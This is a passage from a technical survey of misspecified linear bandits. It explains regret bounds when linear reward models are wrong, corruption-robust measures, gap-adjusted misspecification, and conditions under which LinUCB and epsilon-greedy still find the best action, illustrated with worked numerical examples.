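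Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, handled an unknown error by running several algorithms side by side. Each base algorithm predicts the rewards of the available actions and draws one at random from a distribution that balances high predicted reward against spread in feature space, measured by a log-determinant similar to the one that an optimal design maximises. A parameter γ sets the balance, with higher values making the algorithm follow its predictions more closely. If the misfit may be as large as ε′, γ should not exceed √d/ε′.

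A wrong guess ε′ for the true misfit ε can add substantially to the regret. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the part of the regret due to misfit is of order √d · T · (ε′ + ε²/ε′). If ε is 0.01, the bracket is 0.02 for a correct guess and 0.101, about five times as much, for a guess ten times too high or too low.

When the error ε is unknown, one method runs a copy of the algorithm for each of the levels e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on, about log T copies for T rounds. A million rounds requires 13 copies, and if the true ε is 0.01, the fifth copy, tuned to 0.0067, is close enough. A master algorithm treats the copies as the actions of a small bandit problem and chooses which one to follow in each round.

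The difficulty is that a copy learns only in the rounds in which the master follows it. A good copy that starts badly may get so little data that it never recovers. Foster and colleagues show that this neglect inflates only the estimation part of a copy's regret, which does not depend on ε. They can therefore choose a master algorithm whose own regret bound contains a negative term of just the right size to cancel the inflation, without knowing ε. The result is regret of order

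d√T · log T + ε√d · T

and the ε in it is milder than the uniform error. It is the root mean square, over rounds, of the largest error among the actions available in that round. If badly fitted actions are available in only 1% of the rounds and the fit is exact in the others, this measure is a tenth of the uniform error.

*A Parameter-Free Algorithm for Misspecified Linear Contextual Bandits* (Takemura, Ito and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that does not take ε as an input and has regret of at most √(dT log K) + ε√d·T, up to logarithms. This bound holds with high probability, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the expected regret, and it was the first such bound for a learner that does not know ε. The learner in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) also works without a master algorithm. It returns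 to a safe policy when there is evidence that the misfit is increasing its regret, and it needs only an ordinary regression method that fits past data.

All these algorithms adapt to ε, so their regret is about as low as if ε were given, but it still includes the linear term. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, this term is of order 0.1 per round whether or not the learner knows ε, and the lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues implies that no algorithm can avoid it on every problem while T is below about K/2. To get sublinear regret under a large misfit, the learner must at some point abandon the linear model. Ghosh and colleagues designed a test for this, which first samples a subset of the actions and then decides whether to run a linear algorithm or one that ignores the features. In favourable cases, where the test adds little regret, the total regret is of order min(d, √K)·√T up to logarithms.

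### Why the same ignorance is fatal in identification

Results on pure exploration seem to contradict this. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, where ε is the margin within which an action counts as near-optimal, concludes that a learner with no bound on the misfit effectively has no structural knowledge. The argument goes back to *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne, 2021), where the learner must correctly name the m best actions with a set probability, such as 95%.

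The learner must reach this probability on every reward vector whose uniform error is at most some ε fixed in advance. Before it can stop, it needs enough evidence against every such vector that would make its answer wrong. The number of samples this takes depends on the size of the whole set, even if the actual rewards are almost perfectly linear. A learner that has to allow for an error of 1 gains nothing if the true error is 0.01. If it has to allow for an error of any size, an unsampled action could always be one of the best, and the features cannot be used to rule it out.

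Both results are correct because they concern different tasks. A learner that minimises regret never has to announce an answer or decide when to stop sampling. It can settle on an action that is ε√d worse than the best without detecting this, and its regret bound already includes that loss. An identification algorithm that settled on the same action would return a wrong answer. Réda and colleagues call the regret results a "weak" form of adaptivity. In their view, the regret counterpart of always answering correctly is sublinear regret on every problem in the class, and the algorithms that adapt to ε give up this guarantee.

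In experiments by Réda and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the error bound given to the learner. In one simulation, the true error was 1 and the learner received a bound of 0.5, 1 or 2. It used more samples as the bound rose, and at 1 and 2 the number was close to that of a method without features. In another simulation, with ten actions, they raised the reward of the fourth-best action by 5 and asked for the top three. A standard linear method designed to be wrong in at most 5% of runs was wrong in 96%.

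The features help when the error is small compared with the gap in reward between the last action selected and the first left out. On data about drugs that might be reused against epilepsy, the error was about 0.02 and the gap about 0.06. Both the linear method and the one that allows for error needed about a tenth of the samples that a method without features needed. On music recommendations from Last.fm, the error was 0.21 and the gap 0.02, and the linear method lost its guarantee of correctness.

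The unmodified algorithm in the 2025 paper has a guarantee only if the misfit is less than 1/(2√d) times the distance from the cut-off to the nearest action on either side, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and a distance of 0.1, the misfit has to stay below 0.005. If the learner knows a bound on the misfit, it can widen each confidence interval by √d times that bound, much as phased elimination does with its threshold.

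### Errors on the actions the learner takes

The uniform error counts every action equally, including those that the learner takes once or never. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare it with several less demanding measures. They let the misfit vary between rounds, as it would if someone tampered with the observed rewards. They write eₜ(i) for the misfit of action i in round t, and Aₜ for the action taken in that round.

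The last column of the table gives an invented example. The problem runs for a million rounds, and the linear model is exact except for one action, whose reward is 1 lower than the model predicts. The learner takes this action 100 times.

| Measure of total misfit | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest error in any round, times T | T · max \|eₜ(i)\| | 1,000,000 |
| Root mean square of each round's largest error, times T | √(T · Σₜ maxᵢ eₜ(i)²) | 1,000,000 |
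| Sum of each round's largest error (C∞) | Σₜ maxᵢ \|eₜ(i)\| | 1,000,000 |
| Root mean square error on the actions taken, times T | √(T · Σₜ eₜ(Aₜ)²) | 10,000 |
| Sum of errors on the actions taken (C) | Σₜ \|eₜ(Aₜ)\| | 100 |

The bound for phased elimination uses the first measure, εT. Foster and colleagues state their bound in the second. According to Liu and colleagues, minor changes to that analysis and to the one by Takemura and colleagues would give bounds in the fourth. The four larger measures can each appear in the regret bound with a factor of √d, whereas C requires a factor of d. With 100 features, the misfit term is 10 million under the first measure, which is more than the learner could possibly lose. It is 100,000 under the fourth measure and 10,000 under C.

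These figures need a correction if the misfit is part of the true reward. Liu and colleagues treat the linear part of the reward as the real value and the rest as corruption, so their regret compares only linear parts. Regret measured on the true reward can be larger by up to C plus T times the amount by which the model underestimates the best action. In the table's example, the badly fitted action is worse than predicted and the model is exact for the best action, so the addition is at most 100. If the badly fitted action had instead been 1 better than predicted and the best of all, the addition could have been as large as a million. Such an action is the hidden action of the hard example, and a measure based only on the actions taken cannot detect it.

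For errors that change over time, Liu and colleagues obtain regret of order d√T + min(dC, √d·C∞), up to logarithms, and show that neither misfit term can be improved. The bound with C∞ requires the learner to randomise. If the algorithm is deterministic, an adversary can predict the next action and corrupt only that one. C∞, the sum of each round's largest error, is then no larger than C, the sum of the errors on the actions taken, so the factor d that applies to C also applies to C∞. Phased elimination can be randomised with a small change to step 3, in which the learner draws each action at random from the design instead of taking each one a set number of times. The adversary must then choose the errors before it knows the next action, and the design spreads their effect. The algorithm needs C∞ or C as an input to set its elimination threshold. For a misfit that never changes, C∞ is εT,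 and this bound is no better than the one for ordinary phased elimination.

### Use in problems with changing contexts or rewards

Algorithms that tolerate misspecification are also used in problems where the rewards are exactly linear but something else is known only approximately. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) studies linear bandits in which the available actions vary at random from round to round. It treats each possible weight vector as one fixed action, whose features are the average features of the actions that a learner using those weights would choose. The learner can only estimate these averages from past rounds, so it faces a linear bandit problem with a small misfit that shrinks as data accumulate. It solves this problem by phased elimination. A misfit of order √(d/t) after t rounds would turn the linear term ε√d·t into d√t, which matches the paper's total regret of order d√(T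 log T) up to a logarithmic factor.

Rewards can also be adversarial, meaning the weights θ may differ in every round. For a fixed set of actions, Liu and colleagues obtain regret of order d√T + √d·C∞ here too, or √(d³T) + dC if only the error on the actions taken is counted. When the available actions also change, *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) adds an exploration bonus of strength d/√t + ε/√d. The first term shrinks over time while the second stays constant, like the extra margin in the corrected LinUCB. A further step removes the need to know ε but adds logarithmic factors to the regret bound.

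*An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) reduces the same problem to one with a fixed set of actions, then solves it with an algorithm that is robust to misspecification. The running times of earlier methods grew with K, which rules them out for tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, where every route is an action and K is usually exponential in d.

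## Errors that are small compared with the gap between actions

The bounds with a term ε√d·T hold for every reward vector with uniform error ε, including those in which many actions are almost as good as the best. If the best action is much better than the others, a small error can change every prediction without changing which action the learner takes. With phased elimination's design, the loss without noise is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) per round. If this bound is below the minimal gap Δ, the learner must be taking the best action. With 100 features, that requires ε to be below about Δ/30.

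### A uniform error below about Δ/√d

In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove a guarantee of this kind for problems where the available actions change from round to round. Here Δ is the smallest nonzero gap in any round. If ε is at most of order Δ/√d, up to logarithms, their algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ. This bound does not grow with T, so the learner eventually stops losing reward.

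The algorithm, DS-OFUL (DS for "data selection"), is LinUCB with one change. After taking an action, it adds the observation to its regression only if the action's width w was at least a threshold Γ of order Δ/√d. It discards observations of actions whose rewards it could already estimate with little uncertainty.

Discarding data limits the extra margin that LinUCB needs to allow for misfit. With n observations in the regression, misfit can add up to ε√n to √β, so the extra margin grows like √T if the learner uses every round. DS-OFUL keeps only observations whose squared width is at least Γ². These squared widths sum to at most order d, up to a logarithm, so the algorithm keeps at most about d/Γ² observations however long it runs. The extra margin is then ε√d/Γ, or εd/Δ when Γ = Δ/√d. As long as ε is below Δ/√d, this is at most √d, which is no more than the margin already needed for noise.

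When the algorithm discards an observation, the width is below Γ and the loss in that round is at most 2ε + 2√β·Γ, which is less than Δ with suitable constants. No action has a loss strictly between 0 and Δ, so the loss must be zero. In the other rounds, each loss r is either zero or at least Δ, so r ≤ r²/Δ. The squared losses sum to at most order d², up to logarithms, by the same argument as for exactly linear rewards. Dividing by Δ gives the bound d²/Δ.

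The bound holds only with a chosen probability 1 − δ. In the remaining cases the learner may lose reward in every round, which adds up to δT to its expected regret. Setting δ = 1/T reduces this term to at most 1 but puts a factor of log T back into the bound.

### When the learner does not know Δ

DS-OFUL needs Δ to set its threshold. SupLinUCB, an older algorithm by Chu and colleagues, in effect applies the same rule at many thresholds. It keeps a separate set of observations for each level l = 1, 2, 3, …, with threshold 2⁻ˡ. In each round it starts at level 1 with all available actions. If any action's width is at least the threshold, it takes the action with the largest width and stores the observation at that level only. Otherwise it drops the actions whose optimistic scores are clearly below the highest and moves to the next level with the rest.

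A misfit can cause the algorithm to drop the best action, but the reward of the best remaining action then falls by at most order ε√d per level. About log(d/Δ) levels are enough to bring the margin below Δ. If ε is small enough, the total fall over these levels is also below Δ, so it is again zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SupLinUCB, without knowing Δ or ε, has regret of order d²/Δ under essentially the same condition on ε. The constant is larger because the learner uses samples on the coarse levels. If ε is too large for this result, Takemura and colleagues' bound for SupLinUCB still applies, with its linear term ε√d·T.

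In a simulation with 100 actions, 16 features, ε = 0.02 and Δ ≈ 0.18, the threshold Δ/√d is about 0.045. The averages over eight runs were as follows.

| Algorithm | Regret over 10,000 rounds | Regret in the last 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | 405 | 4.9 |
| LinUCB with the extra margin for misfit | 433 | 1.8 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

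The misfit did little harm to ordinary LinUCB, which was losing only about 0.005 per round by the end. Setting the threshold too high did much more damage, because the learner then discarded observations it needed. The theorem does not cover this simulation. For unit-length features and weights, noise of variance 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the exact condition for DS-OFUL requires ε below about 0.00007, which is about 300 times smaller than the misfit in the simulation.

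Zhang and colleagues also used photographs of cats and dogs. In each round the learner saw one of each, described by 512 features from a pretrained neural network, and received a reward of 1 for choosing the cat. The gap Δ is therefore 1, and Δ/√d is about 0.044. To control the misfit, they removed every image whose reward a linear fit to the full data mispredicted by more than ε. At ε = 0.01, only 3,791 of the 25,000 images remained, and DS-OFUL eventually did better than LinUCB. At ε = 0.5, 20,827 remained. The linear fit still scored every remaining cat above every remaining dog, ties aside, but DS-OFUL did clearly worse than with the smaller misfits, whatever the threshold. Even when some weights rank the actions correctly, the learner still has to find such weights from its own data.

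### Above the threshold

The hard example with nearly perpendicular features also gives a lower bound in terms of the gap. Zhang and colleagues show that if

ε ≥ 3Δ · √(8 log(K)/(d − 1))

there are problems with minimal gap Δ on which the features are of no use. While T is at most of order K, regret is of order ΔT. Over longer horizons it is at least of order K log(T)/Δ, ignoring other logarithms, and a learner that estimates each action separately does as well.

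The lower bound's condition on ε matches the upper bound's Δ/√d up to logarithms and constants, but these factors are not small. With 100 features and a million actions, the lower bound applies only when ε exceeds about 3.2Δ, while the upper bound requires ε to be below 0.1Δ, even ignoring its constants. For errors between these limits, neither result shows whether efficient learning is possible.

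### Errors in proportion to each action's gap

A learner can safely overrate a terrible action by a lot, as long as the action still looks worse than the best, so accuracy matters most for the good actions. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, turn this idea into a condition called gap-adjusted misspecification. It requires weights θ and a fraction ρ, with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, such that for every action i

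|μᵢ − φᵢ·θ| ≤ ρΔᵢ, where Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ

(This ρ is unrelated to the shares ρᵢ of an optimal design.) At ρ = 0 the condition is realizability. For larger ρ it allows substantial errors. In one of their examples, with ρ = 0.7, the condition allows the model to predict 1.25 for an action whose true reward is 0, because the best action yields 2.

The model always ranks the best action first. That action has a gap of zero, so its prediction must be exactly μ⋆. For any other action,

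φᵢ·θ ≤ μᵢ + ρΔᵢ = μ⋆ − (1 − ρ)Δᵢ

which is less than μ⋆ whenever Δᵢ is positive. If several actions tie for best, the model must give them all the same prediction.

It is odd to require the exact value of the best action when only comparisons matter. The weak form of the condition drops this requirement. Let gᵢ be the predicted gap, meaning the highest prediction minus the prediction for action i. The weak form requires

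(1 − ρ)Δᵢ ≤ gᵢ ≤ (1 + ρ)Δᵢ

for every action. The action with the highest prediction has gᵢ = 0, so the left-hand inequality makes its true gap zero as well. All predictions may be too high or too low by the same amount. A constant feature, equal to 1 for every action, lets the learner correct this offset, and Liu, Yin and Wang show that LinUCB with such a feature has the same guarantee as under the strong form, with d + 1 in place of d. If the features already include a constant, the two forms are equivalent.

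### Bounding the loss by itself

For exactly linear rewards, LinUCB's loss in a round is at most 2√β·w, where w is the width of the chosen action. A uniform error of up to ε would add a constant 2ε to this bound. Under the gap-adjusted condition, the added term is a fraction of the loss itself.

Suppose the learner takes action i and loses r = μ⋆ − μᵢ. The model is exact for the best action, so μ⋆ = φ⋆·θ, where φ⋆ is that action's feature vector. The model overrates action i by at most ρr, so μᵢ ≥ φᵢ·θ − ρr. Together these give

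r ≤ (φ⋆·θ − φᵢ·θ) + ρr

Moving ρr to the left and dividing by 1 − ρ leaves only the difference between two predictions on the right. If θ lies in LinUCB's ellipsoid, the choice of the action with the highest plausible reward limits that difference to 2√β·w. Hence

r ≤ 2√β · w / (1 − ρ)

The rest of the proof is unchanged, and regret is at most of order d√T/(1 − ρ), up to logarithmic factors. With ρ = 0.5, the misfit would only double the bound.

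However, the argument needs θ to lie in the ellipsoid, and the misfit also distorts the data from which LinUCB builds it. Noise contributes order d log T to the squared distance between θ̂ and θ, measured in the units of the ellipsoid. The misfit contributes up to 4d times the sum of the squared errors on past actions. Each of these errors is at most ρ times the loss in its round, and by the inequality just proved, the squared losses sum to at most order β·d·log T. The misfit's contribution is therefore of order ρ²d²·log(T)·β. Since β has to cover both contributions, it must satisfy

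β ≥ (a term of order d log T) + c·ρ²d²·log(T)·β

for some constant c. A β of order d log T can satisfy this only if the factor in front of β on the right is below 1, which limits ρ to order 1/(d√log T). With a larger ρ, the β that this proof requires would grow exponentially over the rounds.

LinUCB does not need to know ρ. Liu, Yin and Wang note that 1/√log T is still about 0.19 when T is a trillion, and describe the tolerance as constant for practical purposes. Their exact condition also includes a factor of 1/(8d), which the 0.19 omits. After a trillion rounds with 10 features, and unit bounds on features, weights and noise, the condition allows the model's error on each action's reward to be at most about 0.25% of that action's gap.

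### How large ρ may be

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues obtain a similar limit from the regret bound d√T + dC, where C is the sum of the errors on the actions taken. Each of these errors is at most ρ times the loss in that round, so C is at most about ρ·R(T). Substituting this into the bound gives, up to logarithms,

R(T) ≤ (order d√T) + (order dρ)·R(T)

If ρ is below order 1/(d log T), the last term is at most half of R(T), and moving it to the left side at most doubles the other terms. The same step works for any algorithm whose regret grows linearly with C, including some for multi-step decisions. The algorithm needs an upper bound on C as input, but here a value of order √T is enough.

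Phased elimination tolerates a larger ρ because dropping bad actions also removes the largest errors. Within a phase, the misfit shifts each prediction by at most √(2d) times the largest error among the active actions, and so by at most ρ√(2d) times the largest active gap. For ρ = 1/(16√d), this is about 9% of that gap. As the phases grow longer and the noise shrinks, the algorithm drops the worst remaining actions, which reduces the largest active gap and therefore the possible misfit in the next phase.

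*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, which extends the 2023 paper, proves in this way that phased elimination has regret of order √(dT log(KT)) whenever ρ ≤ 1/(16√d). This limit on ρ no longer depends on T, and the only change to the algorithm is a larger constant in the elimination threshold. If there is a minimal gap Δ, regret is at most of order d log(KT)/Δ. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues independently prove a √T bound for a similar algorithm, with the limit 1/(64√d).

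Liu, Yin and Wang conjectured that some algorithm could achieve regret of order √T/(1 − ρ) for every ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues disprove this with the nearly perpendicular features. Suppose the hidden action yields h and every other action yields 0. The linear model is exact for the hidden action. Every other action has a gap of h, and the model's error there is at most h times the largest inner product between two different feature vectors. The problem is therefore gap-adjusted, with ρ equal to that inner product. With 3T actions, a learner probably won't find the hidden one within T rounds. Such features exist for any ρ of at least √(8 log(3T)/(d − 1)), so for each such ρ regret is linear in T on some problem.

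Apart from the logarithm, 1/√d is thus the best possible limit on ρ. For a million rounds, and again with unit bounds on features, weights and noise, the results give these values:

| Result | Condition on ρ | d = 3 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √T regret for LinUCB | below 1/(8d√log(1 + T/d)) | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| √T regret for phased elimination | at most 1/(16√d) | 0.036 | 0.0063 | 0.0020 |
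| Linear regret on some problem | at least √(8 log(3T)/(d − 1)) | never | never | 0.35 |

"Never" means the condition would require ρ above 1, which the definition excludes. With up to about 120 features, the impossibility result therefore rules out no value of ρ at this horizon. With 1,000 features, it still leaves open all values of ρ between 0.002 and 0.35. The result also requires the number of actions to grow with the horizon, so it does not rule out sublinear regret for a fixed set of actions.

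### How the two conditions are related

A uniform error that is small compared with Δ is a special case of the weak form. Suppose a single action is best and Δ > 2ε. The predicted difference between the best action and action i is off by at most ε for each of the two, so it lies within 2ε of the true gap Δᵢ. Because every other action has a gap greater than 2ε, the best action also has the highest prediction, and the predicted difference is the predicted gap gᵢ. Therefore

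|gᵢ − Δᵢ| ≤ 2ε = (2ε/Δ)·Δ ≤ (2ε/Δ)·Δᵢ

and the weak form holds with ρ = 2ε/Δ. If the features include a constant, phased elimination's limit of 1/(16√d) becomes ε ≤ Δ/(32√d), which is the same order as the threshold of Zhang and colleagues. The converse fails, since a gap-adjusted model can have a uniform error far above Δ if its large errors are on very bad actions.

In the example with four drinks, 2ε is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4, so this conversion does not apply, but one can still compute the smallest ρ directly. The gaps are 0.4 for "neither", 0.7 for each single addition and 0 for "both". The errors must make up a difference of 1.0 between the two pairs of drinks. The gap-adjusted condition allows an error of 0.4ρ on "neither", 0.7ρ on each single addition and none on "both", a total of 1.8ρ, so ρ must be at least 1/1.8 = 5/9, or about 0.56. The weights (0.278, 0.311, 0.311) achieve this. They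 predict 0.278 for "neither", 0.589 for each single addition and exactly 0.9 for "both". The weak form gives the same answer because the features include a constant.

With three features, the proven limits are about 0.01 for LinUCB and 0.036 for phased elimination, so 5/9 is far too large for either theorem to apply. Phased elimination still finds the best drink here if noise is negligible. Equal sampling of all four drinks gives the even fit, which ranks "both" first and "neither" last, so the algorithm eliminates "neither" first. The features can then fit the other three drinks exactly. The limits are sufficient conditions, so an algorithm can still succeed on a particular problem that exceeds them.

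### Unknown gaps and very small gaps

A learner does not know the gaps in advance, so it cannot check whether these guarantees apply. It can still run the algorithms, since SupLinUCB does not need Δ, and neither LinUCB nor phased elimination needs ρ. The choice of algorithm matters because SupLinUCB and phased elimination still have their general bounds if the condition fails, while standard LinUCB does not.

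A more serious objection is that the minimal gap may be tiny when there are many actions. If the rewards of K actions are independent random draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best exceeds the second-best by 1/(K + 1) on average. With 10,000 actions this is about 0.0001, and with 100 features the threshold Δ/√d is then 0.00001. The bound d²/Δ is 100 million, which is uninformative until the learner has played at least that many rounds. Settling on the second-best action would lose only 0.0001 per round, but the guarantee still requires Δ to be large compared with the misfit. When it isn't, only the general bound applies.

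The gap-adjusted condition needs no minimal gap, so it can hold even for a continuum of actions, but it restricts how the reward behaves near its maximum. In a constructed example, the actions x lie between 0 and 1, the features are (1, x) and the true reward is x². The gap is 1 − x², and the line (4x − 1)/3 satisfies the condition with ρ = 1/3. If the true reward is instead 2x − x², the condition fails for every ρ below 1, although the best linear fit has a uniform error of 1/8 for both rewards. It fails because the gap is now (1 − x)², which shrinks much faster near x = 1 than the predicted gap of any sloping line. With eleven evenly spaced actions, the smallest possible ρ is 9/11, and it approaches 1 as the spacing shrinks. Any reward that levels off towards its maximum causes this problem unless the features can represent the levelling off.

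Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that the condition may hold where people have put most of their modelling effort into near-optimal behaviour. This is plausible if they already know roughly which actions are good. But in the drinks example, someone who believed plain water was best might choose the weights that exactly fit every drink except "both". Those weights violate the condition for every ρ, because they miss the reward of "both", whose gap is zero.

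## Large errors that do not change which action looks best

Both guarantees based on gaps limit the size of the errors, either with one limit for all actions or as a fraction of each action's gap. But error size only indirectly measures what a learner needs, which is a fit that ranks the best action first. In the example with four drinks, one fit does this even though it misses every reward by 0.25. Banerjee and Gopalan (AISTATS 2026) therefore study the rewards for which the fitted model ranks the best action first, whatever data it is fitted to. They prove that for these rewards, epsilon-greedy and LinUCB have regret of order √T without any modification for misfit, however large the errors are.

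### Rewards that are safe under any mix of actions

Suppose a learner has spent a share pᵢ of its rounds on action i, and the noise has averaged out. Its least-squares weights θ̂ then minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ(μᵢ − φᵢ·θ)²

In the drinks example, changing the shares changed which action had the highest prediction. The robust region is the set of reward vectors μ, each with a single best action, for which θ̂ ranks that action first under every choice of shares. (The shares must cover d actions with linearly independent features, because otherwise many weights fit equally well.)

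Banerjee and Gopalan illustrate this with two actions and a single feature, which equals 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. A weight θ predicts rewards of 3θ and θ, so action 1 looks better whenever θ is positive. If the true rewards are (20, 3), data on action 1 alone give θ̂ = 20/3, or about 6.7, and data on action 2 alone give θ̂ = 3. A mix of the two gives

θ̂ = (9p₁ · 20/3 + p₂ · 3) / (9p₁ + p₂)

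which is a weighted average of 6.7 and 3. It is always positive, so the model always ranks action 1 first, and action 1 is indeed the best. The uniform error is 2.75 and the gap is 17.

With rewards of (20, 18), the uniform error is 8.5, while the gap between the rewards is only 2. The estimates lie between 6.7 and 18, so they are again all positive. A learner with data on action 2 alone predicts 54 for action 1, which is 34 too high, but it still correctly chooses action 1.

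The same features can also make every fit favor the wrong action. Suppose, in a constructed variant, that the true rewards are (3, 20). The estimates lie between 1 and 20, the model always ranks action 1 first, and the learner loses 17 per round. More exploration would not help, since no mix of data leads to the right choice. Ghosh and colleagues give a two-action problem of this kind on which LinUCB fails.

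For these features, the robust region is the quarter of the plane where μ₁ > μ₂ > 0 or μ₁ < μ₂ < 0. In another quarter, every fit picks the wrong action, and in the remaining half, the action it picks depends on the data.

### Why it is enough to check the exact fits

There are infinitely many ways to divide the rounds among the actions, but Banerjee and Gopalan reduce the test to a finite list. Let J be a set of d actions with linearly independent features, Φ_J the d × d matrix of those features and μ_J the true rewards of those actions. Exactly one weight vector reproduces these d rewards:

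θ_J = Φ_J⁻¹μ_J

The theorem states that μ is in the robust region if and only if every such exact fit θ_J ranks the best action first.

The proof rests on the fact that every weighted least-squares fit is an average of exact fits:

θ̂ = Σ_J c_J θ_J / Σ_J c_J, where c_J = (product of the shares pᵢ in J) · det(Φ_J)²

Banerjee and Gopalan take this formula from a 1996 paper by Anders Forsgren. *A New Identity for the Least-square Solution* (2015) uses the Cauchy–Binet formula, which expands the determinant of a product of matrices, to prove the case of equal shares. The Cauchy–Binet formula also works for unequal shares.

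Let P be the diagonal matrix of the shares. The least-squares weights solve Gθ̂ = b, with G = ΦᵀPΦ and b = ΦᵀPμ. By Cramer's rule, the m-th weight is a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is det G, and the numerator is the determinant of G after b has replaced its m-th column. If Φ′ denotes Φ with μ in place of its m-th column, the matrix in the numerator is ΦᵀPΦ′. The Cauchy–Binet formula then gives, with p_J for the product of the shares in J,

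det G = Σ_J p_J det(Φ_J)²

numerator = Σ_J p_J det(Φ_J) det(Φ′_J)

Cramer's rule also applies to each exact fit, giving det(Φ′_J) = det(Φ_J) times the m-th weight of θ_J. Substituting this into the numerator produces the formula. Sets of actions with linearly dependent features contribute nothing because their determinant is zero.

To prove the theorem, suppose every exact fit ranks the best action k first, so that φ_k·θ_J > φᵢ·θ_J for every other action i. These inequalities are linear in the weights, so they also hold for any average of the exact fits, including θ̂. Conversely, if some exact fit θ_J ranks another action at least as high as k, a learner that samples only the actions in J arrives at θ_J.

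A constructed example with more actions uses the features (1, x), with a different x for each action. An exact fit to two actions is the straight line through their two points on the reward curve. If the reward always rises with x, every such line also rises and ranks the action with the largest x first. Any increasing reward is therefore in the robust region, however curved it is. One example is 2x − x² on the interval from 0 to 1, which is far outside the gap-adjusted guarantees when there are eleven evenly spaced actions.

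### Regret of epsilon-greedy

Banerjee and Gopalan analyse a version of epsilon-greedy that chooses at random with probability 1/√t in round t. Because its data are noisy, the learner fits its weights θ̂ to the average observed rewards μ̂ rather than to the true rewards μ. A noise-free learner would compute the same θ̂ if the true rewards were μ̂, so the greedy choice is correct whenever μ̂ lies in the robust region and has the same best action as μ.

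To use this, Banerjee and Gopalan require μ to be an interior point of the region, so there is some δ > 0 such that the reward vector stays in the region if each reward changes by less than δ. By round t, the random choices alone have sampled each of the K actions about 2√t/K times. The probability that some average is off by δ or more then falls exponentially in δ²√t/K. Once that probability is negligible, only the random choices add regret, at most Δmax/√t in round t, where Δmax is the largest gap. Over T rounds this totals at most about 2Δmax√T.

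The uniform error doesn't appear in this bound. With rewards of 20 and 3, half of the random choices are the worse action, so the regret is about 17√T, or 1,700 over 10,000 rounds. With rewards of 20 and 18, the regret is only about 200, although the model is much less accurate.

Banerjee and Gopalan impose the interior-point condition because they do not establish that the robust region is open. For linear features and finitely many actions, the condition is redundant because their theorem implies that the region is open. By that theorem, μ is in the region exactly when it satisfies a finite list of strict linear inequalities, and these all still hold after a small enough change in μ.

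The maximum size of δ matters more. For (20, 18) it is 1, because a larger δ could reverse the order of the two rewards. For (20, 3) it is only 3, despite the gap of 17, because a negative reward for action 2 would make some of the estimates negative. For the curve 2x − x² with K = 11 actions, the two highest rewards are 0.99 and 1, so δ is 0.005. The exponential term in the proof then doesn't help until about (K/(2δ²))², or 48 billion, rounds have passed. A real learner may succeed much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

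### Why noise makes the proof for LinUCB harder

The argument for epsilon-greedy relies on forced sampling, which eventually makes every average accurate. LinUCB does not force samples, so its averages for actions it rarely tries can stay far from the true means. It also acts on the most favourable weights in its ellipsoid instead of on θ̂. Even if μ̂ lies in the robust region, the ellipsoid may contain weights that rank a wrong action first.

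The standard proof for LinUCB doesn't apply either, because there are no true weights for the ellipsoid to contain. Banerjee and Gopalan instead use θₜ, the fit that the learner would have obtained from its actual choices up to round t if it had observed the true mean rewards without noise. Misfit affects θₜ and the learner's estimate θ̂ in the same way, so the two differ only because of noise. The usual noise bound therefore shows that θₜ lies in the ellipsoid with high probability, with no extra margin for misfit.

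From here the proof follows the realizable case. If the learner takes action i in round t and the best action is k, then

φ_k·θₜ − φᵢ·θₜ ≤ 2√β · w

where w is the width of the chosen action. Let γ be the smallest lead that the best action has over any other action in any exact fit. Because θₜ is an average of exact fits, the left side is at least γ whenever i is a wrong choice. The widths sum to at most order √(dT), up to a logarithmic factor, and √β is of order √d. So the learner makes at most about d√T/γ wrong choices, again up to logarithms. Each costs at most Δmax, which gives regret of order

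(Δmax/γ) · d√T

The ratio Δmax/γ replaces any measure of error. For (20, 3), the exact fit θ = 3 predicts 9 and 3, so γ is 6 and the ratio is about 2.8. For (20, 18), γ is 13.3 and the ratio is 0.15. For the curve 2x − x² with eleven actions, the flattest line has slope 0.1 and neighbouring actions are 0.1 apart, so γ is 0.01 and the ratio is 100.

Their version of LinUCB starts by trying d actions with independent features, so that the fit is unique. They also analyze the more common version, which penalizes large weights. The penalty acts like d additional observations with reward zero, so the list of exact fits also includes fits that use these observations.

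### Changing contexts and the experiments

Banerjee and Gopalan extend both results to contextual problems with finitely many contexts, each of which occurs with positive probability. Each pair of a context and an action becomes a row of Φ, and all pairs share the same θ. A reward vector belongs to the robust region if every exact fit to d of these pairs ranks the right action first in every context. This is stricter than a separate check for each context. On a news site, for example, a model fitted only to weekday readers would also have to rank the articles correctly for weekend readers. Under this condition, regret again grows like √T for both algorithms, up to logarithms for LinUCB. (They also prove a related result for fitted Q-iteration, a method for multi-step decisions.)

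Their experiments use three actions with features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1). For rewards under which action 2 is best, the list of exact fits reduces to

μ₁ < μ₂ < 3μ₁ and −μ₁ < μ₃ < μ₂

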